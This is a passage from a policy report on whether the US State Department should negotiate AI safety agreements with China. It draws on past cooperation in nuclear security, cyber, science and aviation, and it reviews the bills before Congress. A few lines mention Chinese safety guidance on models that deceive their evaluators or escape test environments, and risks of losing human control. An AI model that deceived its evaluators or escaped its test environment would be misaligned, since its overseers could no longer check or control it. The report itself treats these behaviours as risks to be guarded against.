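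The timing suggests that the pledge alone does not explain the decline in Chinese cyberattacks. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, noted that the decline began a year before the two presidents spoke. FireEye's figures in a McClatchy (2018) report put the peak at 72 simultaneous hacking attempts in 2013, with fewer than 30 in the months before the agreement and as few as six afterwards. By those figures, more than 60 per cent of the fall came before the agreement.

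The drop in Chinese hacking could have several other causes. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) considers the public exposure of Chinese hacking in 2013, American indictments and sanctions measures, and Xi's reform of the armed forces, which put scattered hacking operations under central control. The Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014. SecurityWeek describes a further drop just before the summit, when Washington was reportedly preparing economic sanctions. American pressure may have caused that drop, in which case the pledge recorded a concession China had already begun to make. Some hackers probably also changed targets. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky described new activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea.

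These explanations can all be partly true. The pledge may have contributed by giving Xi a public reason to continue a reduction he wanted anyway, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

The improvement did not last. McClatchy reported in June 2018 that Chinese hacking of American companies was rising again, and FireEye had seen a surge against cloud providers, telecommunications companies and law firms, which hold many clients' secrets. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long campaign against firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and alleged that they worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking broke China's commitment. The Chinese foreign ministry denied the charge and accused the United States of inventing facts. The two governments had never agreed on who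 would settle such disputes, and by then they were fighting a tariff war.

### The Science and Technology Agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, in the first month of full diplomatic relations. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, had prepared for the agreement by taking proposals on agriculture, earthquakes, public health, particle physics and space to Beijing the previous summer. Deng wanted foreign science to modernise China, and each government saw the other as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hecker recalls that scientific visits rose sharply after the signing.

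The agreement sets common terms for cooperation, on matters such as who owns an invention, but carries no budget and requires no particular project. American agencies and their Chinese counterparts write their own plans under it, in fields such as fisheries, weather and disease. In the 1990s, American and Chinese health researchers followed nearly 250,000 Chinese women and found that taking folic acid around the time of conception greatly reduced severe birth defects of the brain and spine. Research like this gave scientists in both countries something to lose if politicians let the agreement lapse.

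The US-China Science and Technology Agreement came up for renewal about every five years, which gave its opponents regular chances to end it. It lasted through the crackdown around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the Cox Report, and the first Trump administration renewed it in 2018 despite the tariff war. It was most at risk in 2023, when Republican members of the House committee on competition with China urged the State Department to let it expire, arguing that American research was helping the Chinese military. American forces had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon a few months before, and the members cited a joint weather-balloon project from 2018. Supporters replied that American scientists would lose access to Chinese data, for example on influenza.

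The Biden administration extended the US-China Science and Technology Agreement twice, for six months each time. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024 while negotiators were still working. On 13 December the two governments signed a five-year extension, backdated to August. The State Department said the renewed agreement covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The negotiators also added protection for researchers, stronger terms on intellectual property, equal access to data, a procedure for disputes, and a way to end the agreement if the other side fails to comply. Some members of Congress objected, partly because an administration with five weeks left in office had committed its successor to the agreement.

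The two governments had to drop some subjects to keep the agreement. This is a mixed precedent for a negotiator because it shows that rivals can repair a long-standing arrangement by narrowing it, but also which subjects American officials thought too dangerous to keep.

### Aviation safety

Chinese airlines had a poor safety record in the early 1990s. A crash near Guilin in 1992 killed 141 people, and another near Xi'an in 1994 killed 160. The Civil Aviation Administration of China modelled much of its rulebook on the American one, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped to train its staff. American manufacturers, who were selling aircraft to Chinese airlines, supported the work with money and instructors. Between August 2010 and March 2022 no Chinese airline had a fatal crash of a passenger jet. Newer aircraft and strict Chinese supervision account for much of the improvement,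 and nobody has a good way to measure how much the American help contributed.

The United States and China signed a Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement in 2005 and detailed procedures for recognising each other's approvals in October 2017. A manufacturer first applies to its home regulator, whose engineers check the design calculations, witness ground and flight tests, and issue a type certificate if the design meets the rules. The manufacturer then asks the foreign regulator to validate that certificate. The foreign engineers concentrate on new features and on places where their own rules differ, and accept the home regulator's findings on the rest. For simple parts they may do almost no review. The foreign regulator can still refuse validation, so each country keeps its right to decide what flies in its airspace.

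In practice, the agreement has helped American exports far more than Chinese ones. Chinese regulators have approved generations of Boeing airliners. The FAA has certified the Y-12, a small Chinese propeller aircraft. Its staff also spent years observing how China certified the ARJ21 regional jet, but the FAA did not issue its own certificate. China's larger C919 began carrying passengers in May 2023 without American approval. The agreement created a route to recognition, but each regulator still had to persuade the other that it did competent work.

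The cooperation has survived serious tests. On 11 March 2019, a day after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China became the first country to ground the aircraft, while the FAA still considered it airworthy. The FAA grounded it two days later, and it did not return to regular passenger service in China until January 2023. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators went to China to help, and specialists in Washington worked on the flight recorders. During the tariff dispute of spring 2025, Chinese airlines temporarily stopped accepting Boeing deliveries, and the United States suspended licences for engine technology that China needed for the C919. Both governments used aircraft sales to put pressure on each other, but neither withdrew from the safety agreement.

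### What the lasting cases share

| Case | Shared interest | Risk of transferring capability | Means of checking | Political shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory exchanges | Keeping nuclear material from thieves | Low in the subject, but the participants designed warheads | Joint work at one model vault | Espionage allegations, 1999 | Ended, though civilian work recovered |
| Cyber pledge | Avoiding sanctions and a wider quarrel | Low, since neither side shared technology | Security firms' counts of intrusions | Tariff war and American charges, 2018 | Broken, on the American account |
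| Science and Technology Agreement | Research results, data and public health | Moderate, and growing as China caught up | Published results and agencies' own oversight | Campaign against renewal, 2023 | Renewed on narrower terms |
| Aviation safety | Fewer crashes and more aircraft sales | Moderate, since certification skills help an aircraft industry | Tests, inspections and crash investigations | 737 MAX grounding and tariff disputes | Continued |

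Both lasting arrangements had users outside the security services, airlines that needed aircraft and scientists who needed data, who could explain what they would lose if cooperation ended. The warhead laboratories' cooperation had only its participants to defend it, and they were under suspicion. The lasting arrangements also had formal agreements that officials could amend, while only the two presidents could renegotiate the cyber pledge.

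The best-supported lesson is that a best-practice agreement on AI should involve CAISI and a Chinese civilian institute rather than any body with a role in weapons. The 1999 scandal hit both civilian and military nuclear scientists from the same countries, working on the same subject, but only the civilian cooperation recovered. Because the two groups were otherwise so similar, the comparison suggests that civilian participation made the difference. Einhorn's narrow terms of reference offer a weaker lesson, since they probably kept sensitive technology out of the exchanges but did not protect the programme from an accusation.

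Four cases cannot prove more than this. The two efforts that lasted both had commercial users, a formal agreement and a civilian subject, so the record does not show which of these matters. Governments may also sign formal agreements only when they already expect to get along. The record would look worse if it included space, where Congress has largely barred NASA from dealing with China since 2011, or the military hotlines that Chinese officers have left unanswered. How long cooperation lasts is also a poor measure of its value. The cyber pledge may have spared American companies a great deal of theft in two or three years, while a long-lived agreement can have little substance.

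### Where AI may differ

Some proposals for the AI dialogue closely resemble the laboratory programme. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that government specialists regularly exchange testing and safety techniques, without bargaining. Neither country's precautions would depend on the other's, which avoids the problem of broken promises, and the vault in Beijing shows that specialists can do useful work on such terms. But AI testing would be harder to separate from capability than nuclear security was from weapons design. Fences and bar codes don't reveal how to build a bomb, whereas a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain much of what a weapon maker would want to know.

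Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, adds that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military or intelligence value that neither government is likely to give up. The agencies least able to share information may therefore hold some of the best knowledge about these dangers.

The cyber pledge had a source of evidence that an AI agreement would lack. Stealing files leaves traces on the victim's network, and the victim has every reason to call in an investigator. A Chinese or American developer that skipped a test before release would do so inside its own offices, and there might be no victim until much later. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, similarly argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that arms inspectors can count missiles, but would find it much harder to count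 algorithms or work out everything that one of them can do.

Aviation regulators can recognise each other's work because they largely agree on what a safe aircraft is. Engineers learned from decades of crash investigations which parts fail and how to test them. AI evaluators have no comparable history of failures, and Sullivan notes that experts disagree even about how far the technology will go. Werbach still sees a technical opening in standards that would let one country accept another's assessments of AI systems, much as aviation regulators do. The two countries would first need tests that both trusted. The United States would also need a regulator with the power to refuse a model, as the FAA can refuse an aircraft.

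The Science and Technology Agreement has the longest record, and the State Department already manages it, but it also shows the obstacles to an AI agreement most clearly. American officials preserved it by promising that it would not help develop technologies such as AI. It works best for public agencies and scientists who intend to publish, while frontier AI developers are mostly private companies that guard their methods. The State Department would also have to defend an AI agreement to some of the same members of Congress who wanted to end cooperation on basic research.

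## Deciding whether to negotiate

Almost nobody in the American debate wants the two governments to stop discussing AI. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, is one of the sharpest sceptics, but in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* he supported a narrow dialogue even though he predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. The free-market R Street Institute, in *AI Dialogue with China*, likewise advised the administration to talk but sign nothing. The dispute is over how much to expect from talks, what to offer for an agreement, and whether to keep restricting China's chip supply in the meantime. A mandate to negotiate agreements would require the State Department to go beyond the talks most sceptics accept, so their objections apply directly to it.

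### The argument for talks

Supporters of negotiation first point to dangers that cross borders. On 18 September 2026, 29 House Democrats led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent, warning that a model trained in one part of the world can be misused in another and that the United States and China had no reliable way to inform each other (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). McGuire accepts much of this and agrees that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation.

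Supporters also claim that one country's precautions are not enough because attackers can switch to models from the laxer country. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* and proposes common non-binding guidelines on what models should refuse to do. The guidelines would help less if a third country produced an equally capable model, or if attackers had already downloaded one. For now, the most advanced systems come from the US and China, so the premise of a two-country approach holds.

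Talks must also be useful to governments that distrust each other. Chan thinks they can be, because both governments want to catch the same attackers and could share examples of what those attackers ask models to do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), argues that leaders who can't see any of the other side's precautions will "assume the worst" about its recklessness. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more self-interested reason from former American officials, who expect talks to show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable.

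China would learn about American weaknesses in the same way. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the news site Semafor in May that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, answers that each side should set clear limits on what it shares and that the American government should consult American developers first.

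Singer, who also works at Carnegie, thinks the chances are better than in 2024 because Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own evaluations for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. The evidence about Chinese companies is weaker. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release in the past year. The other five may have run tests without reporting the results, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

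On 23 September, the day before the planned Washington summit, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen urged Trump to seek a formal agreement, not just talks, on developing, testing and using frontier models, with "technological verification" of its terms, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and said that talks should not delay stronger safeguards at home. The House members had asked for a sustained dialogue to develop shared standards and red lines, set up a crisis channel, limit the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and put researchers in contact. Within days the presidents endorsed a dialogue and an incident channel, which met part of the House request,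 but they announced neither a pause nor any verification.

Both letters came only from Democrats, but at least one Republican senator also sees a need for talks. James Lankford of Oklahoma told Semafor that the two countries needed to discuss parameters so there could be some international agreement.

### Whether China would keep its word

McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, so he predicts that they will resist any limit that stops them from catching up and probably break one if they accept it. He adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

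The senators point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed on nuclear limits and ways to check them. But McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, argues that those negotiations achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, and that Chinese leaders have never had a similar experience. He slightly overstates the history, since the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. But neither government needed to test there, so the exception fits his view that rivals readily give up only what they don't need.

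R Street cites two earlier treaties as warnings. Japan accepted limits on its battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw and then built freely, after the other signatories had planned their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street blames both failures on weak verification and how little a country lost by defecting. That explanation fits the Soviet case much better than the Japanese one, because other navies could count battleships and Japan announced its departure two years in advance. An AI agreement would be more like the convention than the naval treaty, since outsiders would struggle to distinguish a compliant research programme from one that broke the rules.

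The exchange without bargaining that MacCarthy and Schonander propose avoids this danger because neither side makes a promise it could break. This is a good answer to McGuire and R Street on exchanges of methods. It doesn't extend to the senators' formal agreement or pause, which would constrain both countries and so would need checking.

Former American officials who have dealt with China tend to expect little from talks on AI safety. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel asked seven of them, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety work, to rate twelve subjects for a government dialogue. The former officials gave only two subjects better than even odds of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every subject. The sample was only thirteen people, mostly Kimmel's own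 contacts, so it cannot establish the real odds. The former officials may also be judging AI by failures in other fields, such as the unenforceable 2015 pledge against commercial hacking. Still, their doubts deserve attention because they have dealt with Chinese officials. Kimmel, a former diplomat, concludes that narrow cooperation remains worthwhile on dangers such as biological and chemical weapons.

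### Whether China would use talks to get chips

McGuire and Singer agree that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted relief from export controls. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain technology. Singer thinks the two sides simply expected different conversations. In either case, a Chinese request for chips is dangerous only if the United States grants it.

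Most American participants in this debate would refuse to trade chips for safety commitments. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, and McGuire and the Brookings paper both call for keeping export controls out of the AI talks. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer pressed Trump to restrict China's access to chips in the same weeks that Van Hollen's group asked for an agreement.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations is an exception. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he suggests that Washington consider looser controls in exchange for a safety pact, because the controls have not prevented China from building powerful AI. McGuire says they have materially slowed China, and expects it to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Both can be right, since China can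 be slowed and still build strong models. The better argument against Mallaby's trade is that it would be unequal. Chips keep working in Chinese data centres for years after delivery, whereas China could abandon a safety promise the next day, and the United States might not find out.

Events in 2026 have so far given the objection little support. The administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January, before the two governments had announced any AI dialogue. It tightened its controls in November, just before the Shenzhen meeting.

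### Whether talks would slow the United States

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). R Street makes a similar argument about American limits on American firms. Kimmel describes a related problem, in which a government that likes the existing situation drags out negotiations so that nothing changes.

The objection is strongest against a pause. Suppose both countries agreed to stop at the level the best American models have reached today. McGuire put China about eight months behind, so American developers would stop at once while Chinese developers could continue for roughly eight months. A pause that started everywhere on the same day would treat the two sides more evenly, but the American government would need a way to tell whether Chinese laboratories had stopped. An exchange of testing methods has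 neither problem, because no developer has to wait for anyone in the other country.

The administration was hostile to international rules before the dialogue began. The diplomatic chapter of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) includes countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and closing gaps in chip controls, but none of its seven headings proposes talks with China. In passages quoted by Nextgov, the plan supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In the same speech, quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called the technology "almost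 completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and needed careful management.

Supporters of talks can fairly reply that a non-binding exchange between two governments isn't global regulation. An exchange leaves American law unchanged, while an international body might write rules that the United States disliked. Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to extend American influence. In May he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the work and then taking them to the rest of the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The reply doesn't apply to a binding agreement on testing before release. Trump's words "anything to control" would plainly cover such an agreement, even with only two signatories, so a mandate to seek one would order diplomats to pursue something the president has publicly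 opposed.

### China's objections

Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July, Xi spoke against "overstretching the national security concept".

Some American statements support that suspicion. McGuire wants the United States to widen its lead until China has little leverage, and then negotiate limits. Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. MacCarthy and Schonander partly accept the Chinese complaint, arguing that Washington should not use safety talks to limit the abilities of Chinese models, or to press Chinese developers to stop releasing models openly while American policy encourages open models at home.

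Some Chinese experts, however, warn that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argue that only China and the United States can lead an effective global response, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*. An official Chinese standards committee has also published safety guidance that covers models deceiving their evaluators and escaping from test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. If the United States proposed testing for these behaviours, it would therefore be asking Chinese developers to do something their own authorities already recommend.

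The other Chinese complaint is that the United States asks for cooperation while denying China the chips it needs. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that Beijing has accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook". Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group thinks that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. McGuire replies that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes. The comparison is imperfect, because AI chips also serve hospitals, factories and shops, so China loses much more than military power. But the Soviet case does show that rivals can withhold technology and still negotiate, and Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip rule.

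Chan expected Xi to seek some limit on how far Washington would go in holding back Chinese AI. Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that Xi has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which he said could set governance rules. Washington has refused such rules, and the limit Xi was expected to seek would rule out the pressure McGuire recommends. American negotiators are therefore unlikely to agree to either the rules or the limit in a best-practice agreement, so China may value the agreement less.

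### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when a promise to test AI models needs to be verified. Suppose two countries each decide whether to make their developers test frontier models before release. Testing reduces a country's own risk by 3 units and its rival's by 4, since a dangerous model can do harm abroad. The country that tests also loses 5 units because its developers release their models later. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

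If both countries test, each gains 3 from its own tests and 4 from its rival's, and loses 5 to delay, which leaves 2. If neither tests, each gets 0, so both would prefer that both test than that neither does. But a country that skips testing while its rival tests gets 4, because it loses nothing to delay, and a country that tests alone gets 3 minus 5, or −2.

| This country | Its rival | Result if testing cuts own risk by 3 | Result if testing cuts own risk by 6 |
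|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 2 | 5 |
| Tests | Skips | −2 | 1 |
| Skips | Tests | 4 | 4 |
| Skips | Skips | 0 | 0 |

If a country's own benefit is 3, skipping is better by 2 units whatever the rival does. A promise alone does not change that, so each country needs a way to check whether the other has kept it. Suppose that when a country is caught skipping, its rival immediately stops testing too, and the country ends up with 0 instead of 4. If the chance of being caught is *p*, skipping is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) on average and honest testing is worth 2, so testing is better only when *p* is above one half. If the rival takes a year to find out, the cheat keeps that year's gains, so the chance of detection has to be higher.

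Now suppose that testing cuts a country's own risk by 6. If its rival skips testing, the country gets 1 (6 minus 5) by testing and 0 by skipping. If its rival tests, the country gets 5 by testing and 4 by skipping. Each country therefore tests regardless of what the other does, and neither needs an agreement or an inspector.

The Biological Weapons Convention resembles the column with 3, because the Soviet Union gained by cheating while others complied. The 2015 cyber pledge belongs there too, if American officials are right that China broke it, and a mutual pause in AI development would as well. The promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons is closer to the column with 6. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. China's existing rules also fit there, because they require some security assessments before companies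 offer generative AI to the public, and China adopted them without any promise from Washington. Those rules cover content as well as safety, so they are weaker evidence that Beijing would pay for tests meant to guard against biological weapons.

Testing for extreme risks before release, which Bessent wants to discuss, could fall in either column. Exchanging methods might move it. If better techniques reduced the cost of delay from 5 to 2, testing would be worthwhile even for a country whose own benefit was 3. The cost of delay also depends on the race between the two countries. Anthropic argued in a policy memo in May that firms in both countries would feel pressure to release sooner if Chinese models caught up, which would raise the cost of delay in this example. A wider American lead might therefore lower that cost for the United States, but it could raise it for China if its leaders fear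 falling behind as much as McGuire says.

### When each side would be right

Talks would make sense if the precautions both governments want are mostly ones each would take anyway, but they lack the methods or confidence to take them well. Both delegations would have to include people who run evaluations, and neither could make its cooperation depend on chip policy. It would be encouraging if more Chinese developers published safety results without any American concession. A mandate limited to exchanging methods would need little beyond these conditions.

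Sceptics of negotiation would be right if Washington sought commitments whose burden on each country outweighed the domestic benefits, and had less than an even chance of catching a violation. They would also be right if China again sent diplomats to argue about export controls and the Americans began to bargain over them. McGuire's recommendation to apply pressure first would work only if a growing American lead made Chinese leaders want limits on both countries. That lead could just as easily convince them that they have no time for safety tests.

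China's suspicions would be justified if American officials used what they learned in the talks to design new chip controls or demanded limits on Chinese open models that they did not place on American ones.

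## What Congress can order the State Department to do

The State Department does not need a new law to negotiate with China about AI. The president runs American diplomacy, and a statute dating to 1789 requires the Secretary of State to conduct the department's business as the president directs. State Department officials co-led the Geneva delegation in 2024 on that basis, and Rubio could propose talks on testing to Beijing this month if Trump approved. A mandate from Congress could provide money and require someone to explain to Congress why nothing had happened. It would also stay in force if Bessent left the Treasury and his successor had no interest in AI.

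### Powers the department already has

Congress gave the Secretary a more specific role in 1978, in provisions on science and diplomacy now in sections 2656a to 2656d of title 22 of the US Code. Under section 2656d, the Secretary has "primary responsibility for coordination and oversight" of all major science and technology agreements and activities with foreign countries. The Secretary must weigh scientific merit, access to results, commercial effects and national security, and must give the Secretary of Defense a chance to raise security concerns before negotiations on an agreement begin.

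An agreement between CAISI and a Chinese institute to compare evaluation methods would probably fall under this provision. CAISI could do the technical work, but the State Department would oversee the agreement. The provision doesn't require the Secretary to start anything, however, and it sets no deadline. Officials who want to limit the State Department's involvement can also describe their talks as something other than science. Bessent, for example, holds his talks as part of trade consultations.

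### Where a mandate can come from

A statute is the most durable source of a mandate because it stays in force until Congress repeals it or it expires, and a later president cannot cancel it by executive order. It is also the hardest to get, because the president must sign it or two-thirds of both chambers must override a veto.

Congress can also attach conditions to the department's money. In annual appropriations acts, it can forbid a use of the money, reserve a sum for one purpose, or withhold part of a budget until an official does something. These conditions usually expire with the year's funding, so Congress has to renew them. The committees that write the acts also publish reports containing instructions. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that such instructions do not legally bind an agency unless Congress puts them in the act itself. Agencies mostly follow them anyway,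 because the same committees will write next year's budget.

A president can act without Congress, and much faster. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Secretary of State to lead work with allies and partners on AI outside military and intelligence matters. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could assign the China talks to the State Department within a day, and the next president could reverse that just as quickly.

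Members of Congress often express an opinion instead of giving an order, using a clause that begins "It is the sense of Congress that". Such a clause is not legally binding, and neither is the letter to Trump from seventeen senators that the Senate Commerce Committee published in September.

### The Liccardo-Kiley bill

The proposal closest to a full mandate is a bill from two California representatives, Democrat Sam Liccardo and independent Kevin Kiley. Liccardo's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced that they would introduce it on 22 September 2026, two days before the Washington summit. IANS published the fullest account of the bill's contents but did not include a bill number. No committee appears to have taken it up by early December.

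Its central clause would direct the State Department and other parts of the administration to negotiate safeguards with China on model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and verification. The sponsors want these safeguards to be binding and verifiable. Everything the two governments have agreed on AI so far is non-binding, and another non-binding agreement, such as a list of shared best practices, would fall short of the sponsors' aim.

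In practice these would be duties on companies, and no general federal law yet imposes them on American developers. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would fill part of that gap by requiring companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

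The negotiators would have to focus on loss of human control, failures to keep systems aligned with their intended purposes, major cyber risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The list does not include the use of AI in conventional warfare, so the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced after Shenzhen would mostly fall outside the bill. The State Department could therefore satisfy the clause without putting that understanding into writing.

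Another clause would have the two countries set up a hotline for serious AI risks or incidents. Congress cannot legislate for China, so the clause could only instruct American officials to try. Within days of the proposal, the two presidents agreed on an incident channel. If Congress passed the clause now, it would mainly give the American end of that channel a basis in law.

The bill would also remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. Export law is probably the main barrier. This may be the most useful part of the bill, because Congress wrote the restrictions and can relax them without depending on Beijing or the president's enthusiasm. Liccardo wants the change because he thinks leaders can't negotiate usefully until specialists have done technical work, including developing safety metrics, testing protocols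 and verification methods.

Participating experts could not share proprietary intellectual property, information that would help with distillation, or sensitive cybersecurity and national security information. These limits address the fear that the talks would enable theft, but the last limit could also stop experts from sharing the most useful tests. Whoever decides what counts as "sensitive" would largely decide what the experts could discuss, and a cautious agency lawyer would have reason to read the word broadly. A separate instruction would direct the Commerce Department to pursue protections against the distillation of American models. If China would have to agree to those protections, the negotiators would be asking Beijing to restrain its own companies.

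CAISI would be authorised to receive $100 million to bring together experts from industry, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing, evaluation and verification. An authorisation only permits the spending. CAISI would get no money until Congress also appropriated it, and Congress often appropriates less than it authorises. The amount is still large compared with the up to $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute.

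Finally, the State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress on the negotiations every month. The United States and China planned two sessions of their dialogue between September and November, and at that pace most monthly updates would contain little new. Officials who must report every month tend to reuse the previous month's text, and members of Congress may stop reading it.

### Bills that order reports on China

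Most of the other proposals that involve the State Department would have it study Chinese AI rather than discuss AI with China. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered one as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, 2026). The Secretary of State would have 180 days to assess how foreign adversaries (defined as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) use generative AI for malicious purposes, and would repeat the assessment every year for three years. Each assessment would cover incidents from the previous year, such as propaganda, cyber operations or help with weapons, and recommend responses. The department would have to post the unclassified part on its website.

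Baumgartner's bill includes a nonbinding sense of Congress clause stating that the State Department "must take diplomatic steps" on adversaries' use of AI, including through talks with individual countries and "the promotion of responsible state behavior". The bill's binding requirements begin with the assessments.

Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, have proposed a far longer report. Their *China AI Power Report Act* would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to report jointly on Chinese AI within 180 days and then yearly for three years. The sixteen required assessments range from chip factories and design software to humanoid robots and the effectiveness of American export controls. A few would help a negotiator directly. The Secretaries would have to describe the alignment training behind leading Chinese models, compare the models'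 cyber and biological abilities with those of American models, and analyse Chinese efforts to prevent loss of control over AI. They would also have to establish whether Chinese developers must show their systems to the government, which an American delegation would want to know before proposing any joint rule on testing.

The House Appropriations Committee put a shorter version into its draft bill for the State Department's 2027 budget. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026), the department would have 180 days after enactment to deliver a report that names the Chinese companies that are "specific AI leaders" and compares American and Chinese approaches to AI safety, ethics and security risks. The committee had never before put AI provisions about China into its foreign affairs bill, as the South China Morning Post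 also reported.

A public list of leading companies could discourage cooperation. Chinese developers know that American agencies restrict Chinese technology companies they consider dangerous. A developer on the list might publish less about its models, including the safety results that American officials say they want.

The drafters also disagree about who should do the work. Delegate James Moylan of Guam proposed an amendment very similar to the Husted-Warner bill, but it gives the task to the Secretary of Commerce alone (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Another bill, H.R. 9326, would direct the State Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, to support American participation in writing AI standards (FastDemocracy, 2026). That duty could bring American and Chinese experts into the same standards meetings,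 though its stated purpose is American leadership. A Senate bill, S. 3952, has a title on international cooperation and a section on CAISI (U.S. Congress). A statutory basis for CAISI would matter to any agreement on testing, because a Chinese institute would want assurance that its American counterpart will still exist in three years.

| Proposal | Who must act | What they must do | Duty to talk with China | Last known step |
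|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liccardo-Kiley bill | State, Commerce and others | Negotiate binding safeguards and update Congress monthly | Yes | Sponsors announced it on 22 September 2026 |
| Baumgartner amendment | State | Assess adversaries' malicious use of AI, yearly | No, only a sense of Congress on diplomacy | Offered in June 2026 |
| House draft appropriations bill for 2027 | State | Report once on Chinese AI and name leading companies | No | Committee draft, spring 2026 |
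| China AI Power Report Act | Commerce and State | Report yearly on Chinese chips, models and policy | No | Senate bill, 2026 |
| Moylan amendment | Commerce | Much the same report | No | Text dated June 2026 |
| H.R. 9326 | State and the standards institute | Support American work on AI standards | No | Referred to a House committee on 15 June 2026 |

Reporting requirements are easier to pass than a duty to negotiate because members who distrust China and members who want talks can both vote for them. The reports are also useful preparation for talks, but the State Department could deliver every report in the table on time without ever meeting a Chinese official.

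### What happens to the bills in January 2027

This Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, even if a committee has approved it or one chamber has passed it. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number, its cosponsors must sign on again, and it starts over in committee.

Little time is left to pass the China bill. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena reported that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Liccardo said then that he had not seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who launched the package, hoped to combine the bills into one for a vote in December. Neither he nor Liccardo described the China bill as part of it.

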